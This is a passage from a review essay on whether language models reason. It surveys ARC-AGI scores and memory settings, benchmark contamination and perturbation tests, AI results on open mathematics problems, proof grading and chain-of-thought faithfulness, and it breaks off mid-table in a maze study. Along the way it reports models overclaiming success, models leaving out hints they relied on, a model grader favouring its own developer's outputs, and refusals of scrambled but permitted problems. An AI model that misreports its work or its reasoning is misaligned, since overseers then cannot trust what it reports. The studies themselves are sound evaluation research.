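Chollet's 2019 paper introduced 1,000 puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of input and output grids made up of coloured cells. The test taker must work out the rule and draw the output grid for a new input, including choosing the output grid's size. In one puzzle, a diagonal line bounces off a red obstacle. In another, the output shows whichever shape appears most often in the input. An answer is correct only if every cell is right.

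The puzzles contain no words. They assume only knowledge that some psychologists think people are born with, such as that objects persist, that some things pursue goals, and how small numbers and simple shapes work. This is meant to make comparisons between people and machines fair. Chollet acknowledged that researchers have not settled exactly what knowledge is innate.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, now runs the tests, and its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the changes between versions. ARC-AGI-2 (2025) kept the grids but made the rules more complex, for example by requiring several steps or giving shapes a symbolic meaning. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of turn-based games on a 64 × 64 grid. The player can press a few keys, click on cells and undo moves, but gets no explanation of what the controls do or how to win.

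| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical time for people | 30 seconds | 300 seconds | A few minutes for most games |
| Check that people can solve it | At least one of three people with high IQs solved each puzzle | At least two people solved each puzzle | At least two of ten people finished each game |
| Best AI score by November 2026 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

The foundation says that people can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-3, by which it means that at least two testers finished each game. A typical person would not necessarily finish them all.

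Scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend on how many moves a model makes compared with a human baseline, which comes only from people who completed the level. The ratio is squared, so a model that takes 100 moves where the baseline is 10 gets 1% for that level. Thinking between moves does not lower the score. The number of moves roughly corresponds to "experience" in Chollet's formula, but it covers only experience within the game, not what the model learned in training, which may be most of the formula's denominator.

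### Scores and costs

A program that used brute-force search over hand-written operations won the first ARC-AGI-1 competition, in 2020, with a score of about 20%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (September 2024) reported scores of 5% for GPT-4o and 18% for a preview of o1. Three months later, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. Chollet, quoted in Willison (2024), called this a surprising step and noted that OpenAI had trained o3 on the public puzzles.

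ARC-AGI-2 then brought scores back down. At the end of 2025, ARC Prize listed Claude Opus 4.5 as the best commercial model, with 37.6% at $2.20 per puzzle. A system that used Gemini 3 Pro to repeatedly revise its answers scored 54%, but at $30 per puzzle. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of ARC systems, finds that systems with similar accuracy can differ in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand.

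When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the best model scored 0.50%. By autumn the leading models had nearly perfect scores, as these figures from ARC Prize's *Results* show:

| Model (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 (November) | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.00% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (November) | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (September) | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.44% |
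| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October) | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| Grok 4.7 (September) | 90.2% | 61.4% | 10.05% |

DeepSeek's model beats Grok 4.7 by 17 points on the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 but does worse on the games of ARC-AGI-3, so skill at the puzzles does not guarantee skill at the games.

The ARC-AGI-3 scores also depend heavily on how a model's memory is set up. In ARC Prize's standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. With a "provider adapter", it also keeps its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. OpenAI had argued for these features that July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with the features turned on.

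ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the two set-ups for a newer model. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% for about $26,000 in the standard set-up and 99.9% for about $19,000 with the adapter. This part of the test has 55 games, so the cost per game was about $475 in the standard set-up and $340 with the adapter. Human testers received about $13 for each game they attempted and another $5 if they completed it.

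The gap remains for the newest models. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scores 100% with the adapter and 70.3% without it, and that Claude Fable 5.2 has the best standard score, 81.2%.

The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that Chollet had opposed special set-ups, arguing that ordinary people can do new tasks without instructions or tools, so a generally intelligent machine should not need special handling either. This is a good objection to a set-up with hints about the games, but a much weaker one to the adapter, because human players also remember what they were thinking a moment ago. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score.

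With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. It also invented a compact notation for recording the rules of each game and planning its moves. This is close to what Chollet meant by building a new method from known parts.

### Invented languages

Researchers can also make tasks unfamiliar by altering known mathematics problems or inventing a language. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described fictional languages in plain English, gave no examples, and asked models to write in them or translate into them. The languages combined features that are rare or unknown in real languages, so the most familiar-looking text was often wrong.

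The models in this study received the rule and had to produce examples, whereas ARC-AGI test takers see examples and have to find the rule. The study therefore tests whether a model can apply a new rule, and provides little evidence about whether it can discover one. Unlike ARC-AGI, it uses no grids or images, which is an advantage.

Zimmerman and colleagues tested a strong version of the "stochastic parrot" idea, which holds that surface statistics, such as which words tend to appear together, can explain everything a language model does. They used three families of tasks:

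- The first checked whether a model used a feature because the instructions called for it, or only because the prompt had mentioned it.
- The second told models to disregard ordinary similarities of meaning.
- The third asked for translations that kept the relationships in a text but changed its form completely.

The researchers ran each task 50 times on GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama and two versions of Qwen, one with thinking turned on and one with it off. Every rule was clearly followed by at least one model, and most rules by most models. Some translations matched a complex answer key exactly. But performance varied a lot, and one translation language was much harder than another. Llama, which had no training in following instructions, moved less in the right direction than the other models.

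Zimmerman and colleagues conclude that surface statistics can't explain these results and that the models must have represented some of what the instructions meant. They don't rule out pattern matching, because everything in the study counts as pattern matching if patterns can be arbitrarily abstract, so they consider it more useful to ask which patterns a model can learn. They also found that familiar wording still strongly influenced the models' output, and they don't claim that the models understand or reason as people do.

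The aim was only to show that such abstraction exists, so it doesn't matter much that GPT-4o dates from 2024. One clear success is enough to refute the strong parrot hypothesis. But we can infer little about the best models of late 2026 from the failures of these older models.

### Practising on similar puzzles

Whether a puzzle is unfamiliar depends on what a system has already seen. Chollet wrote in 2019 that a good test should be impossible to practise for, and that nobody should be able to generate new tasks for it at will. Language models have made such a test very hard to create. A developer can use a model to generate and solve millions of grid puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on the correct ones. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Chollet admitted that this kind of brute force might beat his test.

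His foundation now thinks that something like this has happened with ARC-AGI-1 and 2, whether or not the labs intended it. In a test of Gemini 3 Deep Think, it gave the model the grids as arrays of numbers, with a prompt that mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor colours. The model still wrote that 3 was green and 6 was magenta. ARC-AGI uses the same colours for those numbers, so the model had probably seen a lot of ARC-AGI data in training.

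Competition entries are openly specialised for the tests. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that used a freely available model on limited hardware and scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3 on the competition's public leaderboards. Frieder attributes the results to a combination of many design and training choices, including reinforcement learning for one of the selected entries on each test. In Chollet's terms, a good part of that skill came from prior knowledge and training rather than from the ability to learn new tasks efficiently.

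In response, the foundation made the private ARC-AGI-3 games unlike the 25 public ones, so that practice on the public games would help less. It also tries to keep specially prepared systems off its official leaderboard, because their scores partly measure the ingenuity of the people who prepared them.

An experiment supports this second policy. Researchers built software to help models play three public games, and the foundation then tested it on other public games they had not seen. With one such program, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. Preparation that helps a model with one game may therefore not help with another.

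The foundation can't inspect the training data, so neither response can show whether a lab trained its model on thousands of home-made games in the style of ARC-AGI-3. The rise in scores from 0.50% to nearly 100% in six months could come from better general learning, targeted practice, better memory settings or all three. Memory settings can't explain all of it, because GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up.

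The definition therefore has the same practical weakness as Nwadike and colleagues' account of reasoning as search. Under both, whether a model counts as reasoning depends on what it was trained on, which outsiders usually can't check.

### Whether the puzzles test something narrower

Low scores on the grids may reflect poor perception rather than poor reasoning. People see a shape at a glance, whereas a language model may have to reconstruct it from rows of numbers. The foundation replies that perception isn't the limiting factor in ARC-AGI-3, because Opus 4.6 could play a game well through the same interface once added software gave it the right strategy. That is good evidence only if the software didn't also help the model read the grid.

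This objection matters less for the leading models now, since their high scores show they can cope with the format. It still matters for interpreting earlier failures. OpenAI's experiment showed that GPT-5.6 Sol lost many points because of how the test handled memory, so its low official score was poor evidence that it couldn't work out unfamiliar rules.

High scores are also open to doubt. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* warns that a definition tied so closely to one class of puzzle may end up measuring aptitude for those puzzles. Models have solved some puzzles in ConceptARC, a related collection, by using unintended shortcuts. Chollet himself wrote in 2019 that nobody had shown whether ARC scores predict performance at anything else, and he listed this as a weakness. He compared his hopes for the test to the computer scientist Allen Newell's hope in 1973 that progress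 in chess would carry over to other abilities, which did not happen.

### A new version after each high score

Each time models have done well on one of its tests, the foundation has released a harder one. Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4 is due in early 2027 and will require models to come up with new ideas, not just apply known ones. Critics could fairly ask whether any score would satisfy the foundation.

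The foundation answers that the series measures the remaining gap between AI and people, which changes as AI improves. It had also said in advance that a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would not prove that a system has general intelligence. Chollet similarly said that passing the first version, ARC-AGI-1, showed that a system had some fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems, but gave little indication of how much. Willison quoted this statement on his blog in January 2025.

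This is a reasonable way to track progress towards human-level AI. But the designers choose tasks that current models fail, so a low score on the newest version can't show that a model doesn't reason. The foundation itself says in *ARC-AGI-3* that modern models "excel at reasoning" and cites their progress on ARC-AGI-2 as confirmation.

It adds the qualification that models reason well only in fields where they have enough knowledge and where answers can be checked exactly during training. It claims that human reasoning is not bound by knowledge in this way. This overstates the contrast, since a person who knows no medicine can't reason their way to a diagnosis. But people do seem to need much less practice, and Chollet designed his formula to capture that difference in efficiency.

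### What the five solvers had learned before

In Chollet's view, whether a solver reasoned depends partly on what it already knew, so the answers and written steps aren't enough to classify all five solvers of the remainder problem. The solver that recalled the answer did not reason, and neither did the one that used a shortcut it had learned from similar questions.

The solver with valid steps reasoned in Chollet's stronger sense if it knew only how to multiply and divide and worked out the method itself. If it had already learned a standard method for finding remainders of large powers, it just filled in a template. The solver with invalid steps may also have put together a new method, but that method fails on 7^50, so it did not acquire the skill. The silent solver could have done any of these.

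A tester could find out more by inventing an operation, such as multiplying two numbers and adding the first. The tester might show each solver that 2 ∘ 3 = 8 and 3 ∘ 5 = 18, then keep adding examples and count how many the solver needs before it gets new cases right. If none of the solvers had practised on similar puzzles, one that needed three examples would rank well above one that needed three hundred.

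## Whether high scores could come from memory

Almost no definition of reasoning includes repeating a memorised answer, so a high score is poor evidence of reasoning if the questions were in the model's training data. The first dispute is therefore about how much of a score memorisation can explain.

### Leaked questions, near-duplicates and practice

The simplest case is exact leakage, where the training data contains the test questions. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) measures its effect by training one copy of a small Qwen model on 15,000 clean examples, and another on 10,000 clean examples plus three repetitions of six whole benchmarks. The leak raised the average score from 42.5% to 53.3%, and the score on AIME 2025 from 21.7% to 40.0%. The second copy still missed most of the AIME questions, although it had seen each one three times.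 A third copy, trained on 1.2 million clean examples, averaged 61.2%.

Recall also produces signs in a model's performance. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) found that very small models trained on leaked mathematics problems had brittle performance, which depended on the length of the solution and on how randomly the model chose its tokens. The largest model had 344 million parameters, far fewer than a commercial model, so these signs may be harder to find in practice.

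A near-duplicate has the same content as a test question in different words, so filters that look for matching text miss it. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched for near-duplicates in the later training data of Olmo 3, an open model. They then trained models on near-duplicates, and scores rose even on questions from the same benchmark that had no duplicate in the training data. At realistic rates of contamination, near-duplicates could raise these scores about as much as exact copies, or more. The gains did not carry over to related benchmarks.

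Heavy practice on one type of problem, as in Nwadike and colleagues' example of the 10,000 school problems, raises scores on the whole type, including new questions, even without duplicates. Fodor (2025), in *Line Goes Up?*, notes that coaching people on part of an IQ test similarly improves their scores but makes the test less predictive of how they do on other tasks. A model with this much practice may be very good at word problems, so its score is misleading only as a measure of something broader.

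Contamination affects coding tests too. *BenchChecker* (2026) examines the ten leading submissions to two bug-fixing benchmarks. After accounting for contamination, success rates fell by up to 11.8% on SWE-bench Verified and by up to 55.9% on Multi-SWE-bench. These are relative drops, so a 50% success rate that fell by 11.8% would become about 44%. The Multi-SWE-bench submissions used older models, and its tasks are generally harder, so comparing the two figures doesn't isolate the effect of model age or task difficulty.

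### Altered school arithmetic

Outsiders usually can't search a lab's training data, but they can look for memorization with a perturbation test. The test changes details of known problems, such as replacing 7^100 with 7^50, and checks whether accuracy holds.

The best-known example is *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), which turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates, generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers, and tested 25 models. For 21 of the models, the score on the original questions was above the centre of the scores on the altered sets. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names.

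Mirzadeh and colleagues also added irrelevant clauses to math problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Such clauses lowered scores by up to 65%, and the researchers suggested that models imitate steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically.

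For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) wrote new problems instead of altering old ones. Their test, GSM1k, has 1,205 problems in the style of GSM8K, and they took care to match its difficulty. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems. Two models whose training data predated GSM8K also scored about the same on both tests.

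Some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems, and those more likely to generate GSM8K's text tended to drop more, which suggests partial memorisation. But the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Even Phi-2, a small model that lost 6%, solved more than half of the new problems. So memory inflated some scores but didn't account for most of the performance.

Later work has weakened the GSM-Symbolic findings. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the original models, using statistics that treat versions of the same problem as related. Only eight models had a statistically significant change in accuracy. The altered problems also contained larger numbers than the originals, and after accounting for this, only four of the eight changes remained significant. A drop can be real without being significant,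 and most of the original changes were drops. However, every model answered versions of the same 100 problems, so the 21 similar results are not independent evidence.

A forum post, *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, retests the effect of irrelevant clauses. Apple had not released its questions containing them, so the post generated 945 new ones and ran them in March 2026 on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Scores fell about as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each clause was truly irrelevant, and only 117 passed. On those, scores fell by 0 to 2 points, a drop indistinguishable from zero.

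If a question mentions that five kiwis are small, a reader might reasonably assume the remark matters. But the filtering relied on a language model to decide which clauses were ambiguous, so it may have removed the ones that language models tend to misread. A panel of people would have judged this better.

### Altered competition problems

School arithmetic is now too easy to reveal much about leading models, so researchers have altered harder problems instead. But a small edit can make a competition problem much harder.

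For *MATH-Perturb* (2025), Huang, Guo and colleagues took 279 of the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark and wrote two variants of each, one that the original method still solves and a hard one that needs a different method. In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three of them are picked at random. The problem is to find the chance that the three sit in consecutive seats, which is 1/12. In the hard variant, the three give presentations in a set order, and the second presenter must sit next to both the first and the third. When the three sit together, the second presenter is in the middle only a third of the time, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got the hard variant wrong in 10 of 20 attempts, sometimes because it solved the original problem instead.

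On the easy variants, o1-mini did as well as on the originals, but it scored 16 points lower on the hard ones. Huang and colleagues inspected 20 errors and estimated that memorised methods caused 40% of its failures.

The results also include a clear case of leakage. MATH has a public training set, which developers are free to use, and a separate test set. After the easy changes, a model called MetaMath-13B fell from 32.3% to 7.3% on problems from the training set but rose from 5.2% to 7.8% on problems from the test set. Its score fell only on problems whose originals it could have trained on. The score of o1-mini did not drop by even one point on either set.

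Two further tests used problems from the Putnam, a competition for university students. *Putnam-AXIOM* (Gulati, Miranda and colleagues, 2025) changed the variable names or constants in 100 problems. All 19 models scored lower on the changed versions, and for ten of them the confidence intervals for the original and changed scores did not overlap.

*An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (Hao, Zhai and Wan, 2025) compares two kinds of changes to 1,051 Putnam problems. Some variants only rename the symbols, while others rewrite the problem so that the same plan works in a new setting. Across 18 models, scores fell by about 10 points on the rewritten problems and by much less on the renamed ones.

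Some rewrites are harder than their originals. One original asks for the best proportions of a buoy made from a cylinder and two cones, and the ratio of height to radius is two-fifths of the square root of 5. In the rewrite, one cone is shorter, and the same method leads to a cubic equation. Hao and colleagues therefore had a language model compare the difficulty of each pair without seeing any test results. It judged 537 pairs equally hard, and the average drop in score on those was only 3.4 points. Much of the original gap was probably due to differences in difficulty.

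A 2026 update tests a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on a sample of 100 problems. Its score fell 24 points on the rewrites, but this comparison did not control for difficulty. The table shows results for the strongest or newest model in each study.

| Study | Change | Model | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Same method works | o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% |
| Huang and colleagues | New method needed | o1-mini | 94.3% | 78.5% |
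| Gulati and colleagues | New names or constants | o1-preview | 41.9% | 22.3% |
| Hao and colleagues | Garbled symbol names | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 58.8% | 47.1% |
| Hao and colleagues | Same plan, new setting | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 56.6% | 32.9% |

*Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (Kutakh, 2026) found that Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 97.9% on the original school arithmetic problems in GSM8K and 96.6% on altered ones.

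*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent commercial models by scrambling the text of AIME problems, for example by reversing the words, and explaining how to undo it. GPT-5.4 lost 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%, while some open models lost about half. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, mainly because it refused to answer. These results are good evidence that the best models can handle strange formatting, but we can learn little from them about memory, because a model that unscrambles a problem could still recall its answer.

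### What a drop from 90% to 75% could mean

Suppose a model scores 90% on original problems and 75% on altered versions. Leakage would explain this, but so would chance or harder variants.

Chance is the easiest explanation to check. With 20 problems, the model got 18 originals and 15 altered versions right. It may have gone from right to wrong on four problems and from wrong to right on one. If the alterations made no difference, a split at least this uneven would happen 37.5% of the time. With 100 problems, the same percentages might come from 18 changes from right to wrong and three from wrong to right, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance less than 0.2% of the time. Testers have to count separate problems, not versions, because a model's results on 50 versions of one problem tend to be alike. They can also repeat the test, as Hao and colleagues did with DeepSeek-V4-Flash.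 Its score dropped by 26, 22 and 20 points on rewritten problems in three runs, so chance was not the main cause.

Checking whether the altered versions are harder requires solvers who can't have memorised the originals, such as people who have never seen them or models older than the benchmark. If these solvers score 80% on the originals and 70% on the altered versions, added difficulty accounts for about 10 points of the model's 15-point drop, and leakage could account for the other 5. If they score 80% on both, leakage could account for all 15. The subtraction is approximate, because a 10-point drop from 80% may not be equivalent to a 10-point drop from 90%.

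If leakage caused the drop, the drop should also be concentrated in problems that the model trained on, as it was for MetaMath-13B. A developer could test this directly by training a second copy of the model without the original problems. If leakage is the cause, the second copy should do worse than the first on the originals and about the same on the altered versions. Outsiders can compare the model's scores on problems published before and after its training data ends, as long as the two sets are equally hard.

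None of these controls would detect that a model had practised on thousands of similar problems, because the practice would help with the original and altered versions alike. To detect it, testers need problems that require a different method, and evidence that those problems are no harder for someone without the practice. MATH-Perturb provides such problems but not that evidence.

### FrontierMath

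Another way to limit leakage is to keep the problems secret. FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark run by the research group Epoch AI, consists of new problems written by experts. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that the best score on FrontierMath's Tier 4 was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version.

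Testers can't keep their questions completely secret, because they have to send them to a company's servers to test its model. Zhang and colleagues thought that developers would not normally train on the GSM1k questions sent this way, but they kept a few back as a safeguard.

Fodor objects that FrontierMath grades only the final numerical answer, so a model might guess well using complicated but superficial rules. That could explain a few correct answers, but it is hard to see how such rules could produce nearly all the answers to a varied set of research-level problems. Because the steps aren't graded, though, a high score still doesn't show that they were sound.

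### Problems that nobody had solved

In 2026, AI models solved several open research problems. Unlike FrontierMath problems, whose writers know the answers, these had no known answers that could have leaked.

The unit distance problem is to find how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. An OpenAI model solved it in May. Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that the model used only its own chain of thought, without the proof checker Lean. OpenAI published a summary of that chain of thought, which two experts had rewritten with the help of another model. The summary is therefore weaker evidence than the raw text would be of how the model found the solution.

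In September, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The proof shows that a smooth outside force can make the equations produce infinite speeds. About 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours, according to *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026).

The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, each involving up to three variables. Computer scientists had widely assumed that the time needed to solve it must grow exponentially with the number of variables. In October, OpenAI refuted this assumption with a proof checked in Lean, as Fortnow (2026) describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Anthropic announced its own refutation the same month, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, and reported that a Claude model had found the core algorithm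 without human input.

These models can't have copied a stored solution, because none had been published. The 3-SAT result is especially hard to explain as imitation, since many published papers had assumed that no such algorithm existed. A model that only followed their line of argument would probably have repeated the assumption.

A model could still have got an important idea from unpublished work, and whether this happened with the Navier–Stokes proof is disputed. Live Science reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster accuses OpenAI of taking up the method after hearing about unpublished work by him and Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies seeing that work and says that Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool in the preceding two months could not have influenced the model. If Buckmaster is right, the proof is weaker evidence that the agents can find a new method, although they still had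 to turn it into a complete proof. The dispute does not affect the other two results.

### Recombination, search and selection

A new proof can also be built from known methods. Kambhampati suggests that models absorb enough examples of what reasoning steps look like to assemble a plausible result, which people or software can then verify. This explanation is hard to test because human mathematicians also build most proofs from known methods. Chollet described building a new method from known parts as the more valuable kind of reasoning. Kambhampati's explanation would be more convincing if the new proofs were found to closely follow published arguments.

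Much of the result may have come from large searches. If all 10,000 agents ran for the full 88 hours, their combined running time was about 100 years. But blind search would not have been enough, because a proof with 100 steps and only ten options at each step has 10^100 possible paths, far too many to try. The agents must have been good at choosing which paths to explore. Under Nwadike and colleagues' definition, a search that adapts to what it finds is reasoning, so the size of the search is not evidence against reasoning.

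Selection is a better reason for caution. Suppose each attempt at a proof has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being correct, and a program reliably rejects the wrong ones. After 10,000 attempts, at least one correct proof is almost certain, and people who see only that proof might greatly overestimate the model's reliability.

Developers can also choose which problems to report. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 mathematics problems, mostly with a single prompt each. In October it published solutions or progress on 372 of them, or about 9%. Retraction Watch (2026) reports in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* that the company withdrew three of the papers because of a sign error. For open research problems, 9% is a remarkable rate, but a reader who saw only the published results would not know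 that the model fell short on the other 91%.

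## Whether checking the steps is better than checking the answer

Even when a model can't have memorised an answer, getting it right reveals little about the steps behind it. Critics of answer-only tests therefore want process evaluation, which scores the steps, with or without the answer. This is fairly easy for a mathematical proof, where the steps are the answer and a trained reader can follow them. It is much harder for a chain of thought, because the text may not show how the model reached its answer.

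### Olympiad proofs

By early 2025, the best reasoning models did about as well as top students on AIME, which has only numerical answers. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, which requires full proofs. Each model tried each of the six problems four times. Four people with experience of national olympiad teams or team selection marked the solutions, with two marking each problem.

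The best model, a May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 points out of 42, or 30%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini scored between 8.0 and 10.3 points, and the other seven models scored 2.0 or less. The olympiad is harder than AIME, so stricter marking does not explain the whole drop in scores.

Problem 5 shows more clearly what the marking changed. It concerns the average of the numbers in a row of Pascal's triangle, such as 1, 2, 1 or 1, 3, 3, 1, after each is raised to the power k. Contestants had to find every k for which this average is a whole number in every row. The row 1, 2, 1 gives (2 + 2^k)/3, which is a whole number only if k is even, and a few more rows suggest that every even k works. An answer-only test would give full marks for this answer, which is correct. But a proof has to cover infinitely many rows, and no model averaged more than 0.3 points out of 7.

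Flawed logic was the most common kind of error. Models often found a pattern in small cases and asserted that it always held, which works well when only the final number counts. Petrov and colleagues also saw side effects of training on final answers. The model QwQ correctly found that all even numbers satisfy the conditions in Problem 5, but boxed only "2" as its final answer. The models almost always claimed to have solved the problem, whereas human contestants usually know when they have failed.

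Marking proofs by hand is slow, so the researchers also had three models mark them, using the marking scheme and a correct solution. Claude 3.7 and o3-mini awarded points for unjustified steps and inflated some totals as much as 22-fold. o4-mini's marks were closer to the human ones, but it favoured solutions by OpenAI's models, giving them 41.3% more points.

### Gold medals and First Proof

Models have improved since those low scores. Later in 2025, as Quanta Magazine recounts, reasoning models won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which also marks full proofs, and in May 2026 an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem. *Proof or Bluff?* is therefore good evidence that answer-only tests made the models of early 2025 look better than they were, but it does not show what current models can prove.

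First Proof, a project run by a team of mathematicians, applies the same kind of marking to research problems. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) describes its second round, in June 2026. Mathematicians from many fields supplied ten problems. The organisers wanted to test publicly available models, and only OpenAI and three academic groups agreed to the rules. Paid experts then spent two days at Harvard marking the proofs. Journals usually take half a year or more to do this for a single paper.

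The best system, built by researchers at ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, solved six or seven of the ten problems. ChatGPT-5.5 Pro solved four or five. The totals are uncertain because the markers passed any proof with only minor, easily repaired flaws, and some proofs were borderline. With ten problems, one borderline proof changes the score by ten percentage points. Exact matching avoids this uncertainty but ignores the proof.

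The round also tested groups of models working together. According to Howlett, ChatGPT-5.5 Pro combines several models, some of which check the others' work and prompt them to continue. The winning system was built around the same ChatGPT model but could consult a "council" that included Claude and Gemini when it got stuck. The extra points came from the additional checking and advice, so they are weak evidence of how well any one model reasons. The entrants also produced a lot of worthless text that people had to sift through.

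### What a Lean check certifies

The proof checker Lean accepts only steps that follow exactly from its rules, so there are no borderline cases. Petrov and colleagues consider this too harsh for a test, since one small slip can cause Lean to reject a mostly correct proof. Strictness is an advantage, however, when checking a finished result.

A Lean check certifies a theorem only as written in Lean, so people still have to confirm that the Lean statement means the same as the original problem. For example, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one in Lean gives 0, so 3 − 5 equals 0. A translation that overlooks this can turn a hard theorem into an easy one.

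Checking a proof in Lean also doesn't show how the model found it. The model might have made a thousand attempts, and if Lean rejected 999 of them, the success is partly due to Lean. Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that one straightforward reason the best systems work is that ordinary software often guides the model and verifies its output.

### Valid steps and faithful steps

People who want to know how a model found an answer usually read its chain of thought. Nwadike and colleagues argue that the chain needs two separate properties, validity and faithfulness. It is valid if its steps are correct and consistent with one another and with the conclusion, and faithful if it reflects the information the model relied on.

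A chain of thought can be valid or faithful without being both. If a model recalls that the remainder is 1 and then writes out a correct derivation it never used, the chain is valid but unfaithful. If it applies the false rule about even powers of 2 and writes that down, the chain is faithful but invalid. People who grade proofs judge only validity, but anyone who cites a chain of thought as evidence of how a model reasons also needs it to be faithful.

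Nwadike and colleagues suggest testing faithfulness by changing a step that should matter and seeing whether the answer changes to match. Researchers have tried this and several other methods.

### Hints that models don't mention

One way to test whether a chain of thought is faithful is to add a hint to a question, such as a remark that a professor favours option C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably influenced it, and a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint. Anthropic used this kind of test in its 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026), models often left out hints they had relied on, with mention rates frequently below 20% but substantially higher in some settings.

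Reasoning models still describe what influenced their answers more often than ordinary models do. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, added cues to MMLU questions. When a cue influenced the answer, DeepSeek-R1 described that influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training.

How often a model acknowledges a hint depends heavily on the kind of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that in an earlier study of 445 logic puzzles, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A harmful hint conflicts with the rest of the working, which may be why the model mentions it. A helpful hint agrees with the working, so the working can look the same whether or not the model used the hint.

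*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) shows that unfaithful chains also occur on ordinary questions, without artificially planted hints. One sign is a model giving the same answer to two contradictory questions, with a different argument each time. For example, it might answer yes both when asked if one river is longer than another and when asked if it is shorter. Reasoning models were generally more faithful here too, though not entirely.

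These tests mostly detect omissions. Nwadike and colleagues cite a 2025 argument by Zaman and Srivastava that a chain of thought can help produce the answer without listing everything that influenced it. A doctor's notes may leave out a colleague's remark that prompted the diagnosis, yet the medical tests they record may still have been necessary. So when a chain doesn't mention a hint, that is good evidence that the chain is incomplete, but weaker evidence that the model ignored the steps it did write.

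### Mazes with the wrong working

In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues at Arizona State University trained small language models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Before giving a path, each model wrote a record of its search in the style of A*, a standard algorithm that explores the most promising squares first. A* has exact rules, so a program could check every line of the record.

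Some models trained on correct records. Others trained on swapped records, in which each maze came with the correct path but the search record of an unrelated maze. The researchers used two kinds of training maze, one without loops and one resembling caves. These are the results on new mazes of the same kind:

| Mazes | Search records in training | Correct paths | Valid records among correct paths |
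|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | None | 10.0% | – |
| Without loops | Correct | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| Without loops | Swapped | 83.3% | 0% |
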